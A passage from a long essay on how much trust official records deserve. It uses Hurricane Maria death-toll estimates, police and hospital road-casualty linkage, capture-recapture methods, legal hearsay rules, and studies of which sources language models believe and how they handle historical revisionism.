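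The survey's figure of 4,645 is the least precise of these. Interviewers found 38 deaths after the hurricane, compared with about 23 expected from the previous year's death rate. The estimate is therefore based on 15 extra deaths, each representing roughly 320 on the island. Chance alone could move the 38 up or down by about 12, so the real excess in the sample could be anywhere from 3 to 27 deaths, which gives the interval of 793 to 8,498. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because their deaths left no one to interview. Adjusting for them raises the estimate to 5,740, with an interval of 1,506 to 9,889. Harvard FXB Center's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) answers the question "Does your study say that 4645 died?" by giving the range.

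Santos-Burgoa and colleagues' two estimates of excess deaths differ by 1,784, although both start from the same 16,608 registered deaths. The island's population fell by about 8% between September and February as people left for the mainland. The lower estimate includes those people in the baseline population, as an outdated register would, which gives 15,417 expected deaths. The higher estimate excludes them, which gives 13,633.

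Removing the emigrants is clearly right, but doing so lowers expected deaths by 12%, which is more than the population had fallen even by the end. That would make sense if the people who left had been unusually likely to die, but the household survey suggests they were not. Those who left home because of the storm and did not return had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for the rest. The figure of 2,975 may therefore be somewhat high.

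Other analyses support both higher and lower figures. Rafael Irizarry, one of the survey's authors, later estimated about 3,000 excess deaths from death records (IDI-BD2K, 2018). *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,650 more death certificates between mid-September and March than a year earlier, an excess of about 2,180 after adjusting for the smaller population it assumes. It also cites a review that puts the toll at 3,000 to 3,500. A fair reading is 1,300 to 2,100 deaths by the end of 2017 and 2,000 to 3,500 by early spring.

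None of these totals includes people who left the island and died elsewhere. Medical Xpress (2022) reports research that found 514 additional deaths among people of Puerto Rican origin in the United States between October 2017 and March 2018. Some of the dead may have been evacuees.

In August 2018 the governor adopted 2,975 as the official toll, according to Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018). The "official death toll" changed from a count of certified cases to a statistical model's estimate, so an article from June 2018 and one from that September could both quote it correctly and differ by a factor of 46. Researchers also confuse the figures, as when Spagat and van Weezel quote the 1,191 as the figure that accounts for migration, when it is the one that does not, and take it as support for the lower estimates.

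### Linking police and hospital records

Record linkage, which matches the people on one list with the people on another, can show whom each list leaves out. Road injuries suit the method because police and hospitals both record them, for different reasons.

A medical registry has covered road casualties since 1995 in the Rhône, a French department of 1.6 million people that includes Lyon. *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French Departement* describes how 282 health services fill in a form for every casualty they treat. In *Road crash casualties in France*, Amoros, Martin and Laumon (2005) linked this registry to police files for non-fatal injuries between 1997 and 2001.

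| | In police files | Not in police files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the medical registry | 14,398 | 37,216 | 51,614 |
| Not in the medical registry | 8,682 | Unknown | |
| Total | 23,080 | | |

Nobody could have learned from the police files alone about the 37,216 people whom only the health services recorded. But the registry also missed 8,682 people whom police had listed as injured, so it is not a complete reference for checking the police files.

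Amoros and colleagues give the combined total as 59,714, but the numbers in the table add up to 60,296. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites their published result that police recorded 37.7% of 59,714 casualties. A police count of 22,498 would fit both that total and that percentage, so the 23,080 in the table is probably a slip or an earlier count. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

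Linking the registry to police files also shows which casualties the police miss. Among people in the registry, the slightly injured were about a third as likely to appear in police files as the severely injured. Motorcyclists who crashed alone were about a third as likely to appear as those who hit another party. This fits the purpose of a police report, since nobody disputes who was at fault when a rider crashes alone.

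The missing cases distort any rate that uses the police total. *The Decrease in Traumatic Brain Injury Epidemics Deriving from Road Traffic Collision* reports that the share of casualties who died was 4.8% in French national police records and between 1.0% and 1.2% in the Rhône registry. A reader of the police figures would think road injuries are four times as deadly as they are, mainly because the police records leave out so many survivors.

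Rafe and Das note that police in Scotland never recorded 45% of hospital admissions for road injuries. The Scottish researchers, who studied the west of the country from 1997 to 2005, also found that police counts of people killed or seriously injured had fallen by 38%, while the number of hospital patients whom police had classed as *slightly* injured had risen by 4%. They thought that police records had probably not become less complete overall, but that police might increasingly have labelled serious injuries as slight. RoSPA's *Preventing Future Fatalities by Optimising Road Crash Data* still finds significantly more serious casualties in Scottish hospital data than in police figures, especially among cyclists.

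Researchers who lack a second list of names can sometimes compare records against a second total instead. Rafe and Das used Jev, a model that answers fixed questions about a text with probabilities, to find pregnancies in all 5,018,079 police crash narratives written in Texas from 2017 to 2025. Human checks put its sensitivity at 99.9%, and the corrected count was 5,467 crashes, with an interval of 5,306 to 5,577. Birth statistics imply that far more pregnant drivers were in crashes, and the narratives mentioned no more than 3.1% of the implied number in any year.

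Officers mostly recorded a pregnancy when it mattered at the scene, and the driver's own injury was the strongest predictor of a mention. The model read what officers wrote almost perfectly, but its narrow interval applies only to the pregnancies they recorded. As an estimate of the number of pregnant women in crashes, it would be wrong by a factor of more than thirty.

### Estimating the people on neither list

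The empty cell in the Rhône table is for the people whom neither the police nor the health services recorded. Their number is called the dark figure, and statisticians can estimate it from the overlap between the two sets of records.

Let N be the true number of casualties, n1 and n2 the lengths of the two lists, and m the number of people on both. The first list contains a share n1/N of all casualties. If being on one list makes nobody more or less likely to be on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the people on the second list, which is m/n2. Therefore:

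n1 / N = m / n2, so N = n1 × n2 / m

If one list has 600 people, another has 500, and 300 people are on both, the estimated population N is 1,000. The two lists together cover 800 people, so about 200 are on neither.

Now suppose the hospital starts phoning the police about its patients, and the police find fewer cases for themselves. The lists still have 600 and 500 names, but they share 400 of them. The estimate falls to 750, although there are still 1,000 casualties. The lists now cover only 700 people, so 300 are missing, but the formula implies that only 50 are. The greater overlap makes the lists look nearly complete even though they cover fewer people than before.

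The same error can arise when nobody passes on any names. Suppose that half of 1,000 casualties are serious, and that the police and the hospital each independently record 80% of the serious cases and 20% of the slight ones. Each list has 500 people, and 340 are on both, which gives an estimate of 735. The estimate is too low because people with serious injuries were likely to be on both lists. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals of 500 serious and 500 slight cases, but this works only if the analyst knows which characteristic to separate by. Rafe and Das cite a 1995 review in which Hook and Regal say the two assumptions that fail most often are these, that the lists are independent and that people are equally easy to record.

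The formula gives about 82,700 casualties for the Rhône table, of whom some 22,400 were on neither list. The police would then have recorded only 28% of the total. The usual figure of 37.7% is higher because it leaves out everyone both lists missed. Severe injuries push the estimate down, as in the example. The estimate rises when a misspelt name hides a match, which makes the overlap too small, and when the registry includes off-road accidents that police have no duty to record.

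In a later study, *Actual incidences of road casualties, and their injury severity*, Amoros, Martin and colleagues used two-list estimation to calculate correction factors and applied them to police data for the whole of France, allowing for the known biases. For 2004, they estimated 400,200 non-fatal injuries, where police had reported 108,727. They estimated that the true number of serious injuries from 1996 to 2004 was 2.2 times the police count.

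### When agreement between sources counts as evidence

Two sources are independent if their errors have no common cause and neither copies the other. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose a source reports an event 90% of the time when it happened and 10% of the time when it did not. One such report multiplies the odds that the event happened by 9. A second, independent report multiplies them by 9 again, for a combined factor of 81. If the second source copied the first, the factor is still 9. Similarly, if a language model finds a death toll on ten websites that all took it from one press release, the ten websites are no more evidence than the press release alone.

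Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. Separate teams produced the Maria estimates that use death records, each with its own model, so their agreement is good evidence against a gross modelling mistake. But they all rely on the same certificates, so their agreement is no evidence that the registry caught every death. The household survey could test that, although its interval is too wide to be much help. The survey team also subtracted a baseline taken from official 2016 death rates, so their description of the survey as "completely independent" of the registry is true only of the deaths they counted.

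Road deaths in Malawi are a better example of independent support. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* combined police and hospital lists to estimate between 0.192 and 0.209 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The police list alone gave 0.075 and the hospital list 0.051. The World Health Organization had reached a figure similar to the combined estimate with a regression model and survey data. A hospital clerk's failure to record a death could distort the combined estimate but would hardly affect the WHO's in the same way, so their agreement is some evidence for the higher figure.

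### Registers that pass the test

Police records of road deaths are often close to complete in rich countries, as *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* notes, but in Bamako, the capital of Mali, they contained only about half. Scottish statisticians compared police records with death registrations and found that the police had missed very few fatal accidents, if any (Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Reported Road Casualties in Scotland 2010*). The same police forces missed nearly half of the road casualties admitted to hospital. A death involves a doctor, a registrar and usually an investigator, each of whom would notice if the police had no file.

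The Nordic countries have extended this kind of cross-checking to most areas of life. Sweden has given residents a personal identity number since 1947, and hospitals, tax offices, employers and banks use it. People need the number to get treatment or wages, so they have a strong reason to be on the population register and to correct errors in it. Researchers can link records by number instead of guessing from names and birthdays.

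In 2011, Jonas Ludvigsson and colleagues reviewed studies that had checked Sweden's national register of hospital stays, mostly against patients' medical notes. For most diagnoses, 85% to 95% of entries proved correct. These figures cover only people on the register, so they do not show how many others had the same disease but saw only a family doctor. The register's diagnoses also come from the medical notes, so the check can miss a doctor's mistake.

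Even the Swedish population register still lists some people who have moved abroad, because they gain little by reporting that they have left. If they die there and nobody tells the Swedish authorities, they remain recorded as alive, and death rates look too low in any group that often emigrates.

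## How much trust official records deserve by default

Researchers found that Swedish hospital diagnoses and Scottish road-death records were mostly right by comparing them with other records. Most readers have only one record. A language model that looks up when someone was born, or what a prisoner died of, has to decide how much to trust the record before it knows much about the case.

### Reasons to trust first

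Officials are often better placed than anyone else to know what happened, and the law requires them to write down what they know. A court clerk is in the room when the judge passes sentence, which is an excellent reason to believe the clerk about the sentence but not about the robbery, which the clerk did not see.

False entries also carry penalties. A registrar who invents a birth can lose the job and go to prison. Penalties deter best where somebody is likely to notice a false entry. Parents read the date on a birth certificate, but people rarely compare a guard's note of the last cell check with the camera footage unless the prisoner dies.

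Most entries in an official registry are routine, and nobody gains from getting them wrong. If 1% of a million entries are false, a reader who believes one at random will be right 99% of the time. But people seldom ask about random entries. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 entries are in dispute and 200 of those are false. A model that believed every entry and was asked mostly about disputed ones would be wrong about a fifth of the time, even though the registry is 99% accurate.

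The remaining argument is that a reader who doubts everything learns nothing. Philosophers discuss this problem under the heading of testimony, which means learning from what others say. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume held that people believe witnesses because experience has shown that witnesses are usually right. On his view, trust should depend on the witnesses' track record and fall when they contradict each other or have a stake in what they say. Thomas Reid objected in 1764 that small children are the most trusting, though they have no track record to consult. He concluded that people naturally believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Reid was probably right about children, but a natural tendency to believe can still be a mistake.

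In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady points out a difficulty in learning from experience that witnesses are usually right. A person would have to compare many reports with the facts, yet most of what anyone knows about the facts came from other reports. The difficulty is worse for a language model, which learned nearly everything from text that people wrote.

Elizabeth Fricker replied in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that a hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, and should stay alert for signs to the contrary. The hearer need not prove that testimony is reliable in general. Her view suits official records well because a reader who cannot watch the clerk's face can often find out what the clerk was able to see, who checks the entries and who gains from an error. The argument that total doubt teaches nothing is sound, but it supports trusting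 some sources, not official ones in particular.

### What courts presume

Courts have had to turn these arguments into rules. American courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts, because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a public office's records of its own activities and of things its staff observed under a legal duty to report. A separate exception covers registered births, deaths and marriages. The drafters reasoned that officials generally do their duty and are unlikely to remember one entry among thousands.

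The exception has limits that a critic of sources would recognise:

- The opposing party can keep a record out by showing that its source or circumstances make it untrustworthy.
- Prosecutors in criminal cases cannot use the exception for what police officers observed. The Senate committee that considered the rule in 1974 explained that police and defendants are adversaries, which makes such observations less reliable.
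- An official's duty does not extend to bystanders. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York court excluded a policeman's report of a road accident because he had written down what other people told him.

American courts also presume that officials carried out their duties properly unless there is clear evidence that they did not. This presumption of regularity has limits too. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census did not match the evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

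These rules determine who must produce evidence, not how likely a record is to be true. They also assume that an opponent with a lawyer will challenge the record. Someone who asks a chatbot about a police report usually asks alone, with nobody to speak for the other people in it, so a model that adopted the presumption would apply it without the challenge the rules assume.

### Reasons for doubt

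The organization that keeps a record may be a party to the dispute. Between 1999 and 2015, a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed false shortfalls at local branches of Britain's state-owned Post Office. The Post Office kept the records, claimed to be the victim and brought most of the prosecutions itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the branch managers had no access to the evidence they needed. Courts convicted more than 900 people. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of the convictions.

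Officials can also be penalized for accurate records. In January 1937, Soviet census takers counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin had led the country to expect, partly because so many had died in the famine. The government suppressed the census, arrested the statisticians in charge and had several shot. Their successors reported about 170 million in 1939. They had access, a legal duty and a strong fear of punishment, but that fear is a reason to doubt their total.

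People harmed by a record seldom write one of their own. Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they choose facts for a story, and when later generations decide which stories matter. This can happen without anyone lying. From 1817, for example, Jamaican slave owners had to submit a list every three years of the people they held, so a baby who was born and died between two lists appeared on neither.

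Trouillot also shows that officials and colonists can fail to record what they cannot imagine. In 1790 a French colonist in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, assured his wife that a slave revolt was impossible. The revolt that ended French rule began the next year. Reports of calm from such people are good evidence of their own beliefs, but very weak evidence of what the slaves were planning.

Ann Laura Stoler, an anthropologist who worked on the Dutch East Indies, warns against assuming that colonial files simply express the power of those who wrote them. In *Along the Archival Grain* (2009), she reads them for what worried officials, what they argued about and which rumours they believed. One of her cases is Frans Carl Valck, a Dutch official in Sumatra. After attackers killed a planter's family in 1876, Valck blamed the planters' brutality towards their workers, and he lost his post. A historian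 who assumed that all colonial officials wrote the same thing would miss Valck's letters, and one who averaged the files would give them very little weight, even though he was writing against his own interest.

Even when powerless people speak, officials may discount what they say. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads hearers to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. If a clerk thinks a labourer is exaggerating and writes a milder version, later readers see only that version.

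None of this shows that most official entries are false. Omissions weaken conclusions drawn from a missing entry more than those drawn from an existing one. A baby on a Jamaican list was almost certainly real, but a list without babies is poor evidence that none were born. Default trust in a record should therefore depend on the kind of statement and who made it.

### A birth, a death in a cell and a jobs figure

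Suppose a registrar records that a girl was born in a maternity ward on 3 May. The hospital sent a notice, the parents checked the certificate, and nobody gains from a different date. A model should give the date without any caveat.

The known exceptions come from particular circumstances. Officials often enter 1 January for refugees who do not know their date of birth. In 2018, Ireland's child and family agency announced that it had found 126 birth registrations from 1946 to 1969 that falsely named adoptive parents as the birth parents of children placed by one adoption society. If someone with a link to that society asks who their birth mother was, their birth registration is much weaker evidence than most people's, although the date of birth may still be right.

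The first official account of a death in custody deserves less trust by default because the custodian writes it. When George Floyd died in May 2020, Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident during police interaction". They did not mention that an officer had knelt on his neck for about nine minutes, which a bystander's video showed.

In an audit that Maryland published in 2025, outside pathologists reviewed 87 deaths that had followed restraint, mostly by police. In 36 of them (41%), all three reviewers agreed that the death was a homicide, meaning that another person's actions caused it, although the state medical examiner's office had classified it differently. The auditors had picked out suspicious deaths, so the share among all deaths in custody is surely lower.

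If a prison records that a man of 34 died of heart failure at 02.10, a model can trust his name, his age and the date. The exact time and the cause need more care because they bear on whether the guards did their job. A good answer would say that the prison gave heart failure as the cause and mention whether an outside doctor examined the body. It would not suggest that the guards killed him, since many deaths in custody are natural.

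The third case is a figure that a government's opponents have reason to reject. A month before the 2012 American election, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that unemployment had fallen from 8.1% to 7.8%. Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, suggested that President Obama's team had changed the numbers. The government had a motive to do so, but career staff calculated the rate from a survey of about 60,000 households, using the same method as before, and politicians had no part in it.

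A newspaper later reported that an interviewer in the Philadelphia region had invented answers. The Commerce Department's inspector general found no evidence of a plot to lower the rate. He calculated that such a plot would have required 78 interviewers, each hiding every unemployed person in their sample. Chance may have contributed to the fall, because the survey cannot reliably detect monthly changes smaller than about 0.2 points. But unemployment fell to 6.7% by the end of 2013, which fits a real decline much better than a one-off fabrication. A motive to falsify a figure is weak evidence of fraud when the people who have the motive cannot change the figure.

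An agency's protection from political pressure can weaken. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a poor jobs report. Her dismissal does not show that any later figure is false, but it is a good reason to check whether later figures agree with private payroll data and state records.

### Suspicion without evidence

During the 2016 campaign, Trump called the official unemployment rate phony. In March 2017, when the figures were good, his press secretary quoted him as saying, "They may have been phony in the past, but it's very real now." The Bureau of Labor Statistics had not changed its method. Trump and his officials did much the same with the police figures in the Washington dispute, first dismissing them as fake and then citing them as proof of success.

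To catch doubt that depends on which way a figure points, a reader can ask whether the same flaw would count if the figure pointed the other way. They can do this by describing the flaw before looking at the number, deciding how much it should lower confidence and which way it biases the figure, and only then reading the figure. Someone who thinks a survey of 60,000 households is too small to show a fall in unemployment should also think it too small to show a rise of the same size.

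The answer to the test can reasonably be no, because some flaws bias records in one direction. A prison's wish to avoid blame is a reason to doubt an entry of "natural causes", but it makes an entry of "killed by a guard" more believable. When police fail to record assaults, the count is too low, so that failure is no reason to doubt a high count. Anyone who treats two figures differently should be able to name the mechanism that justifies it.

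A known flaw in a record weakens it as evidence but doesn't prove the opposite claim, though readers also commonly treat it as proof. If the officer who ticked "without injury" in the invented police log turns out to have ticked boxes at random, the reader goes back to the odds that applied before reading the entry. The entry would be evidence of an injury only if officers wrote "without injury" more often about injured people than about uninjured ones. That can happen in a cover-up, but whoever claims it happened has to show it.

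For decades, a memorial at Auschwitz gave a death toll of four million, a figure that came from a Soviet commission in 1945. Historians now estimate about 1.1 million. Holocaust deniers wrongly present this correction as a sign that the total of roughly six million Jewish victims must be wrong too. The historians who arrived at that total worked from deportation lists, population counts and German documents, not from the Soviet figure.

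A reader who distrusts everything governments write would have to throw out some of the best evidence of their crimes. In January 1943 the SS officer Hermann Höfle sent a telegram reporting 1,274,166 arrivals at a group of camps in occupied Poland by the end of 1942. He was reporting to colleagues in secret and had no reason to incriminate them, but British codebreakers intercepted the message.

In 2000, a London court applied something close to the symmetry test in the writer David Irving's libel suit against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a Holocaust denier. The judge ruled against Irving, finding that his errors all tended to exonerate Hitler, whereas honest mistakes would have gone in both directions. The pattern was stronger evidence than any single error, because every historian makes some.

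Governments also deny that atrocities and disasters happened. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and Soviet officials hid the disaster for decades. Anyone who simply believed the official account would have been wrong about Kyshtym, but disbelieving all official accounts would also be a mistake, because it would mean rejecting Höfle's telegram.

### Denial and revisionism in model answers

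In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 500 contested events, including Kyshtym. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one based on distortions that governments or ideological movements have promoted. They then asked the models for eleven kinds of text about each event, such as a textbook passage, a museum label or a social media post. Three other language models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual or the revisionist account. A second round of prompts explicitly asked for the revisionist version.

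| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral request | Non-factual answers, revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The models rarely denied an event outright when the request was neutral. Denials made up 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers and 4.2% of Mistral's (roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 75 of all their answers). More often, the models softened the event, left out its worst facts, or presented both accounts as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Such an answer may contain no false sentence, so a reader who does not already know about the event is unlikely to notice the distortion.

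The form of the request also mattered. Requests for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual answers, while requests for fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages produced the fewest. This is encouraging for people who ask direct factual questions. But debate prompts partly ask for balance, so some of the "false balance" is the model doing what the user wanted.

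The neutral rates are approximate. GPT-4.1-mini's rate ranged from 8.3% to 28.2% depending on which model judged the answers. The majority verdict matched that of human raters about 86% of the time, but on a sample of only 30 answers, and no professional historians took part. The category also mixes revisionism with ignorance. When a prompt for a museum label mentioned only a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without naming Kyshtym, one answer described a dam breach that never happened. That is a serious error, but it does not repeat the Soviet account of Kyshtym.

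The much higher rates in the last column mainly measure whether a model will write what a user asks for. Asking a model to defend a country against "false accusations" is asking for advocacy, so the response doesn't necessarily reflect the model's beliefs. The text can still mislead people once it circulates without the request. All five models are small or medium-sized and well behind the leading models of late 2026, so rates in those models may not be as high or as low, but softening and omission are worth testing for in any model.

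The test also cannot show whether a model reasons well about official sources, because many of the distortions came from governments, and a model that disbelieved every government would avoid those. The test would need matching cases in which the official account is right and its opponents' version is wrong.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 text) asks the company's model, Claude, to hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also tells Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason, and counts deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. This permits Claude to dispute an official figure but doesn't encourage it, because Claude's doubts must meet the same standard of evidence.

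OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a guide to good judgement in situations that instructions do not cover. The commentator Mowshowitz lists its five current core values in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), one of which is "Be honest and transparent". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An earlier version included the rule "Assume an objective point of view", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

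None of the five values is about official records, so a model has to work out what honesty requires when the only account of a death in custody comes from the agency that held the person. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", in a passage quoted by KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. The Model Spec and the constitution are good evidence of what the developers want, or want the public to think they want, but weaker evidence of what the models do.

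### Should a model simply defer?

A critic could reply that a system with millions of users should not second-guess public institutions at all. A statistical office has trained staff, publishes its methods, corrects its mistakes and answers to a government that voters can replace. A chatbot that wrongly doubts a vaccine-safety figure or an election result may mislead far more people than one person spreading the same doubt could. Anthropic shares part of this worry, noting that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

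The argument for deferring to official records is strong where institutions are usually right. Suppose 950 of 1,000 official figures are correct, and a model suspects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It will suspect 30 wrong figures and 95 right ones, so only 24% of its suspicions are justified. If it rejected every figure it suspected, it would make 115 mistakes (95 false alarms and 20 missed errors), compared with 50 if it accepted every figure.

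Now suppose the model is just as good at spotting errors, but 400 of the 1,000 figures are wrong, as might be true of causes of death after restraint. It will suspect 240 wrong figures and 60 right ones, so 80% of its suspicions will be right. It would make 400 mistakes if it deferred to the records, and 220 if it rejected the figures it suspects. A model that always deferred to official bodies would treat these two sets of records alike.

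The number of people who use a model is also a reason for it not to defer blindly to official records, because a model that repeats a false official figure spreads it to the same millions of people. For eight months, such a model would have told everyone who asked that Hurricane Maria had killed 64 people. Without estimating the death toll itself, it could have said that 64 was the number of deaths officials had certified as due to the hurricane, and that death registrations had risen by far more. Users would then have had the official figure and a reason to doubt it that they could check.

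## Which sources language models believe

When two sources disagree, language models tend to favor the official one. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also show that this preference is easily overridden.

Language models rank sources consistently, but the ranking changes with the subject, and how often a source repeats itself affects how much they trust it. A single trust score for each source, the habit that Langlois and Seignobos disliked in human readers, therefore describes their behaviour poorly.

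### Invented agencies, newspapers and people

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, built a test in which models cannot rely on what they already know. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The tables in each pair contradict each other on one detail, such as a date of birth or a headquarters. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency (a town's civil registry, for example), newspaper, private person or social media account. The model had to choose one of the two answers.

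Their measure is the change in the model's choice when the source names appear:

preference for source X = P(X's answer, with source names) − P(X's answer, without source names)

If a model gives the registry's date a 50% chance when the sources are unnamed and 70% when they are named, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Every pair of tables appears in both orders, so any bias toward the first table cancels out.

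Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 or early 2025. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution, governments and newspapers, to both kinds of individual, people and social media accounts. The combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second and individuals last. Every model ranked sources consistently, so if it preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

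These results do not show whether the models were right or wrong. The people in the tables do not exist, so neither date of birth is true, and Schuster and colleagues say that no perfect ranking of sources exists for models to match. Preferring the civil registry makes sense for a date of birth, which a registrar has a duty to check, but less sense for a profession, which the registrar probably copied from whatever the person said. The published preferences are averages over all such details, so they cannot show whether any model made this distinction.

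The best answer to many of these questions is arguably that nobody can tell, but when the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% when the tables had no sources and 46% when they did.

Asking a model which source it trusts is not a reliable way to find out which one it will choose. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers about a pair of sources with their choices between them 195 times. In 38 of these comparisons, the model clearly favoured one source when asked and the other when choosing.

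### Saying it twice

The ranking did not hold when information was repeated. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media accounts that gave a different answer, and presented the accounts in three ways. A reader who judges a claim by how many sources support it should respond to the number of accounts and ignore the number of tables.

| Evidence against the government table | Accounts | Tables | Average shift in preference |
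|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

The models did almost the opposite of what source criticism teaches. A second account hardly mattered unless its text appeared separately, and repeating one account counted for nearly as much as adding a second that agreed. When two tables contradicted the government's one, every model abandoned the government's answer. Ranke exposed this kind of double counting in his work on Guicciardini. It is a practical problem for official figures because dozens of news sites copy them from one another.

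Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which they tried on Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They trained a copy of the model to answer a prompt that showed a table twice the way the original model answered when the table appeared once. The sources were newspapers and private individuals in training, and agencies and social media accounts in the test.

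This, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when one side was a government agency and the other had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The effect of repetition fell by 78.3% when the other side was social media accounts.

The method is promising as a defence against spam, but it teaches a model to keep its earlier preferences, not to judge whether they are good, so it would preserve bad ones too. It may also teach the model to discount agreement between independent sources, even though such agreement deserves some weight.

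### News outlets against the model's own answer

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real sources and questions that have answers. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, first asks a model for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. It then tells the model that a particular news outlet gave a certain figure, and asks again. The outlet's figure is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. (Some of the true answers come from official statistics, which the benchmark takes as correct.)

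The 132 outlets fall into six equal groups, by three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The reliability scores combine several sets of professional ratings. Across about 670,000 trials, Ashkinaze and colleagues measured three things:

- Source discernment is the rank correlation between how far the model moved and how reliable the outlet is. It is 1 if the model always moves further for a more reliable outlet, and 0 if reliability makes no difference.
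- Truth discernment is the rank correlation between how far the model moved and how much closer the outlet's figure was to the truth than the model's own. If the truth is 40 and the model answered 50, a claim of 42 is an improvement of 8, and a claim of 80 is an improvement of −30.
- Correct defence is the share of correct first answers that the model kept when an outlet contradicted them.

The table lists the models from oldest to newest.

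| Model | Year | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2024 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
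| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |

Newer and larger models were better at holding on to correct answers and at telling good claims from bad ones, but no better at telling good outlets from bad ones. Given the same claim from two outlets, a typical model moved further for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny (overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). All these models are at least a year behind the best of late 2026, but the lack of any trend is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away.

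A model could fail this test because it misjudges the outlets, or because it judges them well but doesn't use that judgement. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet from 0 to 1 before answering again. The models' ratings correlated with the professional ratings at 0.41, so they were moderately accurate. The size of the models' updates correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they used those ratings only in part. The correlation between updates and the professional ratings rose to 0.089, which is still very low.

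The last correlation was less than half of the roughly 0.19 (0.41 × 0.46) expected if the two failings were separate steps in a sequence. One possible reason is that the models rated each outlet after seeing its claim. A model that treats the figure as absurd may give the outlet a low rating and leave its own answer unchanged, which raises the 0.46 even though the rating reflects the claim and not the outlet.

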